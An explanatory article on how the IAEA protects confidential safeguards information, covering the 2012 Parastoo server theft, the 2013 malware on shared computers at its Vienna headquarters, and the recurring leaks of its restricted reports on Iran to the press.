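# Breaches and leaks of confidential safeguards information held by the IAEA

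## What does the IAEA know about states, and what must it keep secret?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, use accounting, inspection and monitoring to test what states tell the Agency. A state accepts safeguards by treaty, and its safeguards agreement sets what it declares and what inspectors may check. A further agreement called the Additional Protocol, based on a 1997 model text, widens what the state declares and where inspectors may go. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

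The inspectors belong to the Secretariat, the Agency's staff, who work under a Director General. The Secretariat answers to the Board of Governors, whose 35 member states approve safeguards agreements, supervise the checking and decide whether a state has complied. The Board generally meets five times a year, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2024), a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

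Safeguards depend on states giving the IAEA information they would rather keep to themselves, in return for a promise of secrecy. Whether the Agency has kept that promise is disputed. Hackers stole data from one of its servers in 2012, and Iran has complained for about two decades that its confidential information leaks from the Agency.

### From the plant to the Board

Centrifuges in a uranium enrichment plant spin uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, with more passes, material for a bomb. The state has to declare the plant's design to the IAEA and keep reporting how much uranium is in it.

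The operator knows these facts first and passes them to a national authority, which in the United States is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company that wants a document protected must identify the passage and give its reasons, and the regulator weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the Agency. Until 2017 states sent their declarations to Vienna by mail, fax or email, or delivered them by hand, according to Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA announces web-based system for safeguards declarations*. Since then they have also been able to use an encrypted website, the State Declarations Portal.

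The IAEA's Department of Safeguards in Vienna had 757 regular staff at the end of 2018, and the Agency counted 276 inspectors, according to its Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018 to the Board (IAEA, 2019), which the blog Arms Control Law later posted. Inspectors compare a facility with its declared design, check its accounting records against their own measurements, and take samples. Cameras and seals monitor the facility between visits, and some of the equipment transmits data remotely.

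The IAEA analyses uranium samples, used to check nuclear material accounts, at its own laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. It sends many environmental samples, which contain tiny traces of material that can reveal undeclared work, to outside laboratories. Of the 928 environmental subsamples analysed for the Agency in 2018, partner laboratories handled 805. The network had 22 qualified laboratories in the European Commission and ten countries, including China, Russia and the United States. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) describes internal guidelines that keep samples anonymous throughout analysis, so that laboratory staff cannot tell from the label whose plant a sample came from.

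At headquarters, analysts draw up a material balance to check that the uranium received, less what was shipped out, matches what is there. A gap can mean measurement error or missing uranium. The Agency wrote 202 material balance evaluations in 2018, on 52 facilities. A state evaluation group of staff with the relevant expertise considers the result alongside everything else the Department holds on that state. The group also writes the plan for future inspections, which several levels of senior managers and a departmental committee read before the Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves it. So even under a strict need-to-know rule, a fair number of people see at least part of the plant's file.

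The Director General's reports to the Board leave out most of what the IAEA holds on a state, but they can be quite specific. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Director General named three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, where Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material. The Board also expects to be told about Iran's uranium stock. In a November resolution (IAEA, 2025), the Board deeply regretted that Iran had withheld information on its enriched uranium and safeguarded facilities for five months.

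The formal audience for such a report is the 35 governors, but many more people may be able to read it. Member states collect Board papers from a website, GovAtom. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, wrote in a letter that more than 1,000 users from all the Agency's members can open the papers there, and that some of them have left their missions and kept their accounts. The IAEA circulated the letter at his request as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The figure comes from a government in the middle of a complaint, but it is not implausible for an organisation with this many members.

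### What the Agency holds, and what disclosure could do

The enrichment plant supplies most of the categories. The rest come from the wider search for undeclared work that began in the 1990s.

| Kind of information | Where it comes from | What disclosure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design information | The state's declaration; inspectors' checks on site | Give a competitor or a would-be bomb-maker technical detail; help an attacker find a weak point |
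| Material accounts | The state's reports; inspectors' measurements | Reveal a plant's output; tell a thief or an attacker how much uranium is where |
| Locations | Declarations, above all under an Additional Protocol; satellite images | Add workshops and research sites to a target list |
| Camera recordings and sensor data | Agency equipment inside the plant | Show routines, equipment and faces |
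| Sample results | Uranium and environmental samples | Expose real enrichment levels; start an accusation before the state has answered it |
| Names | Declarations, letters, user accounts | Expose scientists, officials and inspectors to recruitment or violence |
| Third-party information | Other states, often their intelligence services | Give away the source; warn the state under suspicion |

Third-party information differs from the other kinds in the table because a leak usually endangers the state that supplied it. Some of it is fairly mundane. In 2018 member states told the Agency about 130 unfulfilled enquiries for nuclear-related products, which the IAEA used to test whether other states' declarations made sense. Other third-party information is far more contentious, and governments under scrutiny tend to reject it. A statement on the Iranian file posted by Iran Watch, a website that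 tracks Iran's weapons programmes, dismisses such information as an unreliable basis for the Agency's conclusions.

States voiced fears about design information during the talks that produced the Additional Protocol. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), written from the minutes for the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory, recounts the debate almost speaker by speaker. Germany worried about centrifuge technology, which it, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States had agreed to classify in the late 1950s, and about site maps, which it did not want to leave the premises. Australia pointed out that guards and fences matter more in some tense parts of the world than elsewhere, and that inspectors who did not need such details should not have them.

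In 2005 Iran asked the Director General to bear in mind the threat of armed strikes on its nuclear sites. Such strikes have since happened. A correction to the IAEA's Board report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists four dates in March and April 2026 on which Iran told the Agency of attacks on the site of its Bushehr power plant. Bushehr's location is public, though, and an attack on a site is not evidence that the attacker had seen the Agency's files.

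### The written promise

The Agency's central duty of confidentiality is in paragraph 5 of the model safeguards agreement, which it published as information circular INFCIRC/153. The Agency must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information" that it learns while carrying out the agreement, and it "shall not publish or communicate to any State, organization or person any information" it obtains that way. Article 5 of Iran's agreement has the same wording.

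This confidentiality rule has two exceptions. The Agency may give specific information to the Board, and to staff who need it for their safeguards work, "but only to the extent necessary" for the Agency to do its job. It may also publish summarised information on nuclear material if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree. Almost every later dispute over the Director General's reports has been about how much detail the Board needs or whose consent is required for publication.

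The duty of individual staff to keep secrets is older than INFCIRC/153. An earlier safeguards text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), bars staff from disclosing secrets to anyone except the Director General and colleagues he has authorised. The Agency's Statute has a similar ban, and under Staff Regulation 1.06 the obligations "shall not cease upon separation from the Secretariat."

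Article 15 of the model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, requires the Agency to maintain "a stringent regime" that effectively protects business, technical and other secrets from disclosure. The regime must include general principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that protect it, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches of confidentiality. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically.

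### Why states wanted more than paragraph 5

Not because of a scandal. In the talks Spain remarked that the Agency had never had a problem over confidentiality, and Rosenthal and colleagues, writing in 2010, knew of no instance in which it had violated paragraph 5. (Iran had already alleged leaks by then. Neither claim settles much, since a well-hidden loss would look the same as none.)

Iraq had built a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. Its discovery, an IAEA booklet on the strengthened system explained, showed that inspectors had to look beyond the material a state declares. The protocol therefore asked states for much more information, including on private research and the manufacture and export of equipment. Committee 24, which was open to all members, negotiated the text in 1996 and 1997, with 61 states attending. At its first session, Japan warned that the volume of confidential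 information would grow significantly, while the draft promised "a stringent regime" without specifying a mechanism. Japan noted that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality.

Several states wanted teeth:

- Germany proposed that every member state treat a disclosure by an Agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws.
- Spain wanted the text to spell out the Agency's responsibility if it failed.
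- Brazil wanted the Agency and the injured state to use all available means against the people involved.
- Korea suggested a small independent commission to watch over the regime.

None of these proposals is in the final article. The Secretariat argued that the protocol should contain a clear legal duty and leave the practical measures outside, where the Agency could keep improving them, and the committee agreed. This was sensible, because computer security rules written into a treaty in 1997 would be obsolete by now. This approach also left the Secretariat and the Board to decide the penalties later.

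During drafting, Britain wanted to cut a phrase it thought unnecessary. Germany, Iran, the United States, Turkey and Nigeria insisted on keeping it so that the same protection would cover what the Agency learns under ordinary safeguards agreements as well as under the protocol.

GOV/2897, a Board paper of February 1997, sets out the confidentiality regime. The Board "generally endorsed" it that March while asking for improvements. After a group of experts met in November, the Secretariat produced a supplement, GOV/2959, which the Board adopted. Further papers followed in 1998, 1999 and 2002. Outsiders know the contents of these papers largely at second hand, and Iran's letter is the fullest public summary. According to the letter, a state can ask the Agency to classify a particular document as "safeguards confidential", and the Agency may then never declassify it without the state's consent.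 Iran is an interested party, but its letter cites paragraph numbers that any other member state could check.

### The controls in practice

The IAEA marks the material underlying its reports to the Board "Safeguards confidential". The reports themselves carry a weaker marking, "For official use only" or, in older papers, "restricted". Iran objects to the weaker marking, arguing that a report based on confidential data is confidential too.

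The IAEA gives staff access to safeguards data according to need. The Department of Safeguards keeps the data in what the IAEA calls a secure IT environment, where software controls who may open what under a departmental authorisation policy. Staff take courses on classifying and handling information, receive simulated phishing emails that test whether they click, and have an easy way to report real ones. According to Iran's letter, departing staff must affirm that they hold no confidential safeguards documents and undertake never to pass on or exploit the contents of such documents.

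Much of the system for protecting this information is fairly new. In 2015, after the 2012 theft and the discovery of malware on Agency computers in 2013, the Agency launched MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology) to replace old software and strengthen security. The programme finished on 15 May 2018, on schedule and within budget by the Agency's account, but that year staff were still rebuilding older databases of measurement data to move them into the secure environment. Information that inspectors carried in the field was another weak spot. The head of the Department set up a working group on it, and the Agency added a module on field security to new inspectors' training only in 2018.

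The State Declarations Portal, which was part of MOSAIC, encrypts the information a state sends to the IAEA and carries messages in both directions. According to the IAEA's *State Declarations Portal (SDP)* page, accounts are limited to people at missions accredited to the Agency and those responsible for safeguards information in their own countries. States could choose whether to use the portal when it launched, and encrypting information in transit does not protect a copy on a ministry's own computer.

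Outsiders cannot judge how well these controls work, because the Agency publishes almost nothing about their failures, for understandable security reasons. The closest available figure is in the IAEA's report for 2018. The Department opened 74 internal "condition reports" that year and closed eleven. But that total covers laboratory quality and radiation safety as well as security, so it does not show how often data was lost.

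### Who can be punished

As an employer, the Agency can withdraw its staff's access, discipline them and dismiss them. In July 1996 the Secretariat told Committee 24 that it was looking at penalty clauses like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and pointed to the oath that all staff take when they are recruited.

The Agency has little power to enforce confidentiality beyond the employment contract. It has no criminal court, so only a state can prosecute, and Agency officials have immunity for what they do in office unless the Director General waives it. Article 15 does not oblige any state to make disclosure a crime, because Germany's proposal to require this was dropped. A retired inspector is still bound by Regulation 1.06 but has no job to lose, a problem Brazil raised in October 1996. Iran has raised the same problem in the case of Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Department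 of Safeguards. It accuses him of violating confidentiality since he left, but did not identify a particular disclosure in its letter.

The Agency has even less power over governments. If a diplomat hands a Board report to a journalist, the Agency cannot penalize the diplomat or the member state he represents. For member states, Iran's 2021 list of demands asks only that the Agency remind them of their responsibilities and investigate violations. For disputes in general, it proposes a confidentiality commission modeled on the chemical weapons inspectorate's, which is close to what Korea had suggested a quarter of a century before. The Agency can only report an outside hacker's crime to a state, which may not want to solve it.

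A state that suffers a loss from a leak has a claim against the Agency. The Secretariat accepted in 1996 that paragraph 17 of INFCIRC/153 applies, under which the parties settle the Agency's responsibility in accordance with international law. But a claim cannot make leaked information secret again, and some states prefer not to hand over their most sensitive documents.

### Breach, leak and authorised disclosure

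People use "leak" for almost any unwelcome appearance of safeguards information, and it muddles three different events.

A **breach** occurs when someone takes information they have no right to access, for example by copying files from a server. It means the Agency's own defences have failed. Malware on a machine shows that a breach was possible, but further evidence is needed to show that any information was taken.

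A **leak** is the unauthorised disclosure of information by someone who had lawful access to it, so better firewalls would not prevent it. The person may be an inspector, a laboratory technician or a diplomat from any member state, and may act for a newspaper, out of conviction or for an intelligence service. Iran alleged a leak in December 2020. Press TV (2020), Iran's state broadcaster, reported Gharib Abadi's complaint that a report on Iran's plan to install more centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant was in the media before Board members had found it. The claim that the press had the report early is easy to accept, but it is unclear who passed it on, and Gharib Abadi himself allowed that the Agency and its members might not be to blame.

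An **authorised disclosure** is publication or sharing that the rules permit, even if the state concerned objects. Examples are the Director General's report to the Board and the annual Safeguards Statement, the public counterpart of the more detailed implementation report. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, defended this kind of openness, arguing that the Agency must protect confidential information and still let outsiders follow how it does its job (FDD, 2017).

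The boundary of the last category is disputed. The correction on the Bushehr attacks, dated 5 June 2026, was marked "For official use only" until the Board lifted the restriction at its meeting five days later, and it is now public. Under the Board's practice, this was an ordinary authorised disclosure. Iran argued in a 2021 letter that a Board decision is not enough, because Article 5 allows the release of only summarised information, and only if the state concerned agrees. Iran's argument is plausible on the wording alone, but the Board has continued to publish.

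## What was stolen in 2012, and what did the 2013 malware reach?

The IAEA has acknowledged two breaches of its own computers. In 2012 hackers posted experts' contact details taken from one of its servers. In 2013 the Agency found malware on shared computers at its Vienna headquarters and told member states that the malware had probably taken data from visitors' USB drives. Both times the Agency said that its own sensitive data was safe.

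### The post of 25 November 2012

On 25 November 2012, a previously unknown group calling itself Parastoo (Persian for "swallow") posted a statement on Pastebin, a website for publishing text anonymously. The group listed 167 email addresses that it claimed to have taken from an IAEA server in Vienna, according to The Register's *Anti-Israel hackers leak nuclear watchdog email addresses* (2012).

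Parastoo wanted the people on the list to sign a petition for an open IAEA investigation of Dimona, the desert town where Israel has a secret nuclear research centre. Outsiders widely believe that Israel makes nuclear weapons there, which Israel neither confirms nor denies. The petition could not have achieved much because Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states accept inspection. The American nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis pointed out in Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) that the Agency has no authority to open such an investigation.

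The demand came with threats. Parastoo wrote that if an accident happened at Dimona, the experts could count as partners in crime, and the group would publish the whereabouts of every one of them. Lewis took this as a threat against anyone who refused to sign. Infosecurity Magazine's *UN nuclear agency compromised by anti-Israel hacktivists* reports that Parastoo also claimed to hold a "total backup" of the server. The group promised to keep the Agency's critical information safe unless someone favoured by the West mixed another "motorbike & magnet bomb cocktail" (DW, *Hackers steal atomic contacts*, 2012). This alluded to the killing of several Iranian nuclear scientists in the preceding years, which Iran's leaders blamed on Israel and the United States (Die Zeit, *Atom*, 2012). RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, understood the group to mean that it would release more personal data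 if the killings went on.

The IAEA confirmed the theft on 27 November 2012. Its spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, said it deeply regretted the publication of information from "an old server that was shut down some time ago". She said the stolen information included, at most, some contact details of experts who worked with the Agency. Dawn's *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012), an Associated Press story, says there were more than 100 of these experts. Sonatype's *U.N. atom agency says stolen information on hacker site* (2012) reports that a Western diplomat did not believe the data included anything on the Agency's confidential work.

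Two days later, Director General Yukiya Amano told reporters that the intrusion had happened several months earlier and that the Agency was confident nobody had stolen safeguards information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didn't steal sensitive nuclear information*. Seed Daily's *IAEA head 'confident' no sensitive information hacked* (2012) adds that he went on to say, "But we don't know anything yet, we are analysing it."

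### The second release

Parastoo posted again within hours. According to *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*, a Reuters report in The Forward, the group claimed to be publishing confidential documents, satellite images, official letters and presentations taken from one of the IAEA's new servers. If that was true, shutting down the old server had not kept the hackers out. Washington Free Beacon's *IAEA Incursion* reports that the group also linked to the Agency's internal "nuclear data section", posted technical details meant to prove it had access, and listed at least 15 parts of the system that it said it controlled. The article describes the episode as a second hack, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because a group with a full copy of one server could have split the contents between two posts and called the later batch new.

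The IAEA could have settled the point, but it declined to comment. (A later profile of the group by a threat-intelligence company, Recorded Future's *Anti-Israel Hackers Parastoo Prepare for OpIsrael Anniversary*, lists the second release as confirmed by officials through Reuters. The Reuters report contains no such confirmation.)

Mark Hibbs, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, looked at the satellite pictures and told Reuters it was not obvious that they contained sensitive or confidential IAEA data. Satellite pictures need not be secret. Amano said in Washington a week later that the Agency buys images from commercial suppliers, according to emptywheel's *Warrick Selectively Edits Amano Remarks to CFR*. An analyst's markings on a picture, or the fact that the Agency had ordered one of a particular building, would reveal more than the picture itself.

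Lewis recognised none of the names on the original list, which was odd for someone in his field, so he looked up what the people did. As far as he could tell, they worked with the IAEA's Atomic and Molecular Data Unit, which compiles reference figures on how atoms and molecules collide and radiate, mainly for fusion research. None had anything to do with safeguards, nuclear weapons or Israel. His check is the best outside support for Amano's assurance because it suggests that the server belonged to a scientific part of the Agency, but it cannot show what else was on the machine.

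The theft of the contact list is established by the Agency's admission and by addresses that anyone could look up. Parastoo's claims are the only evidence that it had a complete backup, access to a new server and confidential safeguards documents.

### How an old server lost its data

Organisations often leave an old server connected after moving its work elsewhere, because someone still uses a page on it or because nobody is responsible for switching it off. The server stops getting updates as more flaws in its software become publicly known, and attackers scan the internet for such machines. The Register suggested that the intruders had used an ordinary web exploit, a well-known type of attack on the software behind a web page, but it gave no technical evidence. Tudor told the Associated Press that the Agency's experts had been working to eliminate a "possible vulnerability" in the server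 even before the hack.

Lewis understood that the Agency had retired the machine without wiping it. Amano's remarks in Washington on 6 December suggest instead that the hackers got in before the Agency took the server out of service. That seems more likely, since nobody can reach a switched-off machine over a network. If Lewis was right, the Agency could easily have prevented the loss by wiping the disks; if Amano was, it could have done so by removing people's details from a connected machine it already suspected was weak.

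A management review from the same year helps to explain how such a machine gets overlooked. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012), which examines how UN organisations are run, found that several IAEA departments had their own computer units alongside the central one, and that security standards therefore differed across the Agency. The chief information officer had limited authority over these units, and the Agency had appointed a central security coordinator only in early 2012.

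The inspectors were not investigating the hack, but the patchy standards they found make it easy to believe that a science unit had a forgotten server. The Department of Safeguards had its own IT security officer, however, so a weak server elsewhere would not necessarily have given access to that department's files. How well the Agency had separated the two networks in 2012 is not public.

### Why a list of names matters

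The list was not safeguards information, because the Agency had not obtained it through inspections. Its theft could do harm, but it did not break the promise of confidentiality in safeguards agreements.

The list's most obvious use is targeted phishing, an email written to fool one particular person. Someone with the list would know that the recipient works on atomic data for the IAEA, and could send a plausible invitation to the unit's next meeting with malware attached. The experts' employers would be most at risk. One person on the list worked in the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, according to the Washington Free Beacon. An attacker who got into a victim's mailbox could then use it to write to Agency staff who know and trust the victim.

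Parastoo told scientists to sign a political demand and hinted at what might happen to them if they refused. A more discreet attacker could approach the same people one at a time and ask for a document or a password.

The physical danger is harder to judge, but it was plausible in 2012. DW reported that Iran had accused Israel and the United States of killing one of its top scientists that year, and that Israel had blamed Iran for attempts on its officials abroad, including one with a magnetic bomb in New Delhi. In that climate it was dangerous to be publicly named as helping the other side build a bomb, even by mistake. The Register made that mistake almost at once, describing the people on the list as allegedly involved in Israel's nuclear weapons programme. According to Lewis, one of them was a Chinese man who builds databases, who could change his password but not easily his name or profession.

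Parastoo apparently never published anyone's whereabouts. Someone who meant to act on leaked information would find a list of inspectors, or of the scientists a state names in its declarations, far more useful than what Parastoo published.

### Who was Parastoo?

Nobody has established who carried out the 2012 hack. The group's name, its anger over dead Iranian scientists and its demand about Dimona, which Iran and Arab states often make, point towards Iranians or people who sympathise with them. When an interviewer in Washington blamed Iran, Amano replied that an Iranian-looking name "does not mean that the origin is Iran" (Charles, 2012, *Recent hacking of U.N. nuclear agency not first attempt*). The hackers' statement also greeted Anonymous and Lulz, hacker collectives that attacked governments and companies for publicity, so its writers either belonged to that scene or were imitating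 it. A source familiar with the case told the German news agency dpa that the attack looked too clumsy to be a government's work, but this is one anonymous opinion, and governments sometimes use unskilled hackers.

Parastoo's later record makes its unproven claims about the IAEA harder to believe. In January 2013 it claimed to have broken into the US Department of Energy. The department confirmed a theft of employees' and contractors' personal data that month and said no classified data was compromised, according to *US Energy Department was hacking victim* (2013). But Parastoo may not have been the thief, because Recorded Future cites a CSO Magazine report that Chinese hackers might have been responsible.

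In February Parastoo announced a theft from IHS Jane's, a publisher of defence reference works, and claimed to have taken 8,500 customer records. The company confirmed that someone had taken data but said it had already published the material, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Anti-Israel Hacking Collective Strikes Again*. The theft took place around 22 November 2012, three days before the IAEA post, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Information Handling Services, Inc. (IHS)*. Parastoo was therefore probably trying several targets at once, and it was willing to present published material as secret. It may well have done the same with the second IAEA release.

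Parastoo's later claims were wilder. It said it had entered the secure systems of the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, but it distributed only public information. It said it had hijacked a drone over Maryland, but nobody could verify this. Eight months after vandals damaged an electricity substation in California, when the attack was back in the news, it claimed to have supported them. Recorded Future concluded that the group had turned from stealing data to claiming credit for other people's work.

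### Infected computers at the Vienna headquarters

On 21 October 2013 the Secretariat sent member states a short confidential note, which Reuters saw the next day. According to the Reuters story, carried in Trend's *Malware infected some U.N. nuclear agency computers* (2013), an internal investigation had found that malware had infected some of the Agency's computers over the previous months. The computers were in common areas of the Vienna International Centre, the UN complex that houses the IAEA.

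The Secretariat believed that the infection had compromised data on some visitors' USB drives, including during the September meetings of the Board of Governors and the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all member states. It did not believe that the drives had picked up the malware or could spread it. The investigation indicated that the infection had not compromised any data from the IAEA network. A spokesman, Serge Gas, said the same publicly that day, according to AFP's *UN atomic agency suffers 'malware' attack* (2013).

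The IAEA has not described the malware. An infection that fits its account could work like this:

1. A delegate wants to print a speech and plugs a USB drive into a shared computer.
2. The computer can now read every file on the drive, including those the delegate has no intention of opening.
3. Malware already running on the computer detects the new drive and copies its contents to a hidden folder. For a few dozen documents this takes seconds.
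4. The malware sends the copies out over the internet, or stores them until the attacker comes to collect them.
5. The delegate leaves with a clean drive, so a virus scan back at the mission finds nothing.

None of this requires access to the Agency's own network if the shared computers were outside it, as visitors' computers usually are. The Agency's statement about its network can therefore be true and still leave out most of the damage. A delegate to the September Board might have been carrying instructions from the capital, a draft resolution, notes on how other governments meant to vote, and a copy of the Director General's latest report on Iran, which would contain inspection findings. Safeguards information may have been taken this way, but no one has shown that it was. The IAEA did not say which files it thought the malware had taken, and it may have been unable to find out.

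It is also unclear whether anyone was after the delegates specifically. Malware that targets USB drives normally copies itself onto them to spread, but this malware apparently did not. The security writer Graham Cluley, in *Danger USB! Malware infects UN Nuclear Agency computers*, had a hunch that this meant someone wanted the files of the people using those rooms. The evidence supports no more than a hunch, since ordinary data-stealing programs also turn up on shared computers and the Secretariat only believed that the drives were clean.

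Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Nuclear Agency Computers Infected with Malware* described Parastoo or another Iranian group as likely to be behind the infection, based on little more than the previous year's theft and an Iranian name. Iran had an obvious interest in other delegations' plans, but so did most of the other governments represented.

### How much the assurances establish

The IAEA investigated both incidents itself. It does not appear to have released a technical account of either, and no independent investigation seems to have been published.

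Amano first gave his assurance four days after the post and repeated it a week later, both times before the investigation was finished. To show that intruders took nothing else, investigators need records of what left a server over several months, and old machines often keep poor records or none. The Agency has not said what records it had.

The strongest point in Amano's favour is that no authenticated safeguards document from this theft seems to have surfaced. Parastoo wanted to embarrass the Agency and had every reason to publish the most damaging material it held, so the absence of such a document is decent evidence that it had none. This does not rule out theft by an intelligence service, which might have exploited the same server weakness before Parastoo did and, if competent, would have published nothing.

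The 2013 assurance is easier to accept because it covers less and the Secretariat had more time to investigate. The Secretariat also volunteered that delegates had probably lost data during two of the year's most important meetings, which an organisation would not invent.

Between October 2013 and October 2026 the IAEA does not appear to have confirmed any further theft from its computers by outside hackers. (Suspicions about inspectors' phones and laptops in Iran are a separate matter.) The Agency has rebuilt much of its safeguards computing since then, and its internal audit office brought in outside specialists for IT security audits in 2021, as the IAEA (2022) told the Board. But its public silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened. The public learned of the 2012 theft because the thieves posted the list, and of the 2013 infection because a journalist saw a confidential note.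 Amano also said in Washington that there had been "some other tries" before 2012, without giving details.

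## Why do the Agency's restricted reports reach the press?

Most of what the public learns about Iran from inside the Agency comes from diplomats, not hackers. Four times a year the Secretariat sends member states a restricted report on Iran, and news agencies often quote it the same day because someone authorized to read it has shown it to a journalist.

### One Friday in November 2026

In a resolution of November 2025, the Board told the Director General, Rafael Grossi, to issue these reports before every quarterly meeting and to send the same text to the UN Security Council. The report for the November 2026 meeting, GOV/2026/63, went out on 13 November.

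A Reuters story quoting the report was online by 11.11 that morning, Vienna time, judging by the time stamp on CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Associated Press had also seen the report, and its story was on the Lebanese news site Naharnet two hours later (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Readers learned that the Agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025. Reuters also included comment from an unnamed senior diplomat (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

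The report also described private letters between Iran and the Agency. Iran had written about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and had stressed the need for confidentiality. The Agency replied on 12 November that it would protect all confidential information. Newspapers soon reported that promise, for instance The Times of Israel in *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

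The Iranian news site Tabnak also said it had received the text exclusively, and published a condensed Persian version under a headline that translates as "Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council" (Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026)). Iran's mission in Vienna receives these reports, as other missions do, so Tabnak's source may well have been Iranian.

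The Board normally lifts the restriction at the meeting where it discusses the report. The IAEA issued a report on 27 February 2026 and the Board released it on 4 March. The Board took longer to release a 2020 report, which was issued on 4 September and released on 16 September, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. The Agency has also put released reports on its website, including one the Board cleared in September 2025 (IAEA (2025)).

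A leak usually makes a report public only a week or two early. The Associated Press quoted the February report on its day of issue (PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026)), and All Israel News relayed the agency's account of the June report six days before its release. Very little of this would have stayed secret, but governments decide how to vote during that time, and the state concerned has to answer headlines about a document it is not supposed to discuss in public.

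### Iran's complaint

After the report on new centrifuges at Natanz leaked in late 2020, Gharib Abadi, then Iran's ambassador in Vienna, threatened legal action. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, he told Iranian television that the reports contained too much detail about safeguards activities, and that the Agency's flawed way of informing its members let them reach the media before they were declassified. He said that Iran's correspondence with the Agency was also confidential, and that the Agency had primary responsibility for protecting both.

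Iran's legal argument does not depend on who leaks the reports, though the leaker is probably a diplomat whom the Agency does not employ. Article 5 permits the Agency to give the Board only necessary detail. If a report includes more than that, the Agency has broken Iran's safeguards agreement by writing it, even if nobody leaks it. The Secretariat has also watched these reports reach the press for years, so it knows when it drafts one that it is in effect writing for publication.

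No lawsuit seems to have followed. An ordinary court would be a poor venue because the Agency has immunity from legal process. Safeguards agreements provide for arbitration of most disputes, but Iran instead set out its case in the February 2021 letter that the Agency circulated.

Iran's language has hardened since. Two days after the November 2026 report, the foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei blamed American and European pressure for the repeated early leaks and called them a structural and intentional flaw in the Agency's management, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In September he had complained that certain countries used the reports to build legal cases against others (Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026)). Governments do use the reports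 this way, and the Board commissions them partly for that purpose. But Sputnik's account offers no evidence that anyone in the Secretariat wants the leaks or arranges them.

### How much detail does the Board need?

To decide whether a state has complied, the Board's governors need to know how much uranium is unaccounted for and how highly enriched it is. A few grams might be a measurement error. In Iran's case the figure was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, which by the Agency's measure would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

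The Board also asked for these details in its resolution of November 2025, which required information on "the locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium, and on the country's centrifuges. The Secretariat can therefore argue that the Board has already decided what information is necessary, and that omitting any of it would be disobedient.

Iran's best reply is that a Board majority led by its accusers decides how much of its confidential information those accusers will read. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have sponsored the recent resolutions on Iran, and Russia and China have opposed them. But Article 5 does not name anyone else to judge what is necessary, and if the inspected state could decide, it could keep facts from the Board. I think most lawyers would say the Agency has the stronger argument, but only on whether the detail may go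 to the Board.

Some of the detail in the reports could help someone choose military targets. The IAEA's reports of February and June 2026 named the seven facilities that had held nuclear material and that it judged the 2025 attacks to have affected, as well as the thirteen facilities that were unaffected. The Board can use such a list to see where inspectors still need to go, but Tehran fears that the United States will use inspectors' information to choose new targets, according to the Iranian outlet ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*.

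The February report also contained the Agency's first confirmation that Iran had kept uranium enriched to up to 20% and 60% in tunnels at Isfahan, as Reuters noted that day (Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026)). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next morning. The timing is not evidence of a connection, because diplomats had already told journalists about the tunnels and a bombing campaign takes longer than a night to plan.

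### Too many lawful readers

The Secretariat can secure its own computers, but it has no control over a copy that a diplomat has printed, forwarded to his capital or read aloud over the telephone. By Iran's count, more than 1,000 people can open Board papers on GovAtom. If each of 1,000 readers independently had a one in a thousand chance of showing a given report to a journalist, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 35 readers it would be about 3%. Real leaks are not independent, because a reporter with a willing contact will go back to that person every quarter, but the calculation shows why a report with many readers is likely to leak even if each of them is very discreet.

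Recipients of the reports also have reasons to leak them. Reuters said Washington could use the February report to support its argument that Tehran had not been open about its nuclear work. A government that wants votes for a resolution gains from a worrying headline before the meeting. Iran can gain too, as when the Associated Press led its November story with Iran's explanation for keeping inspectors out.

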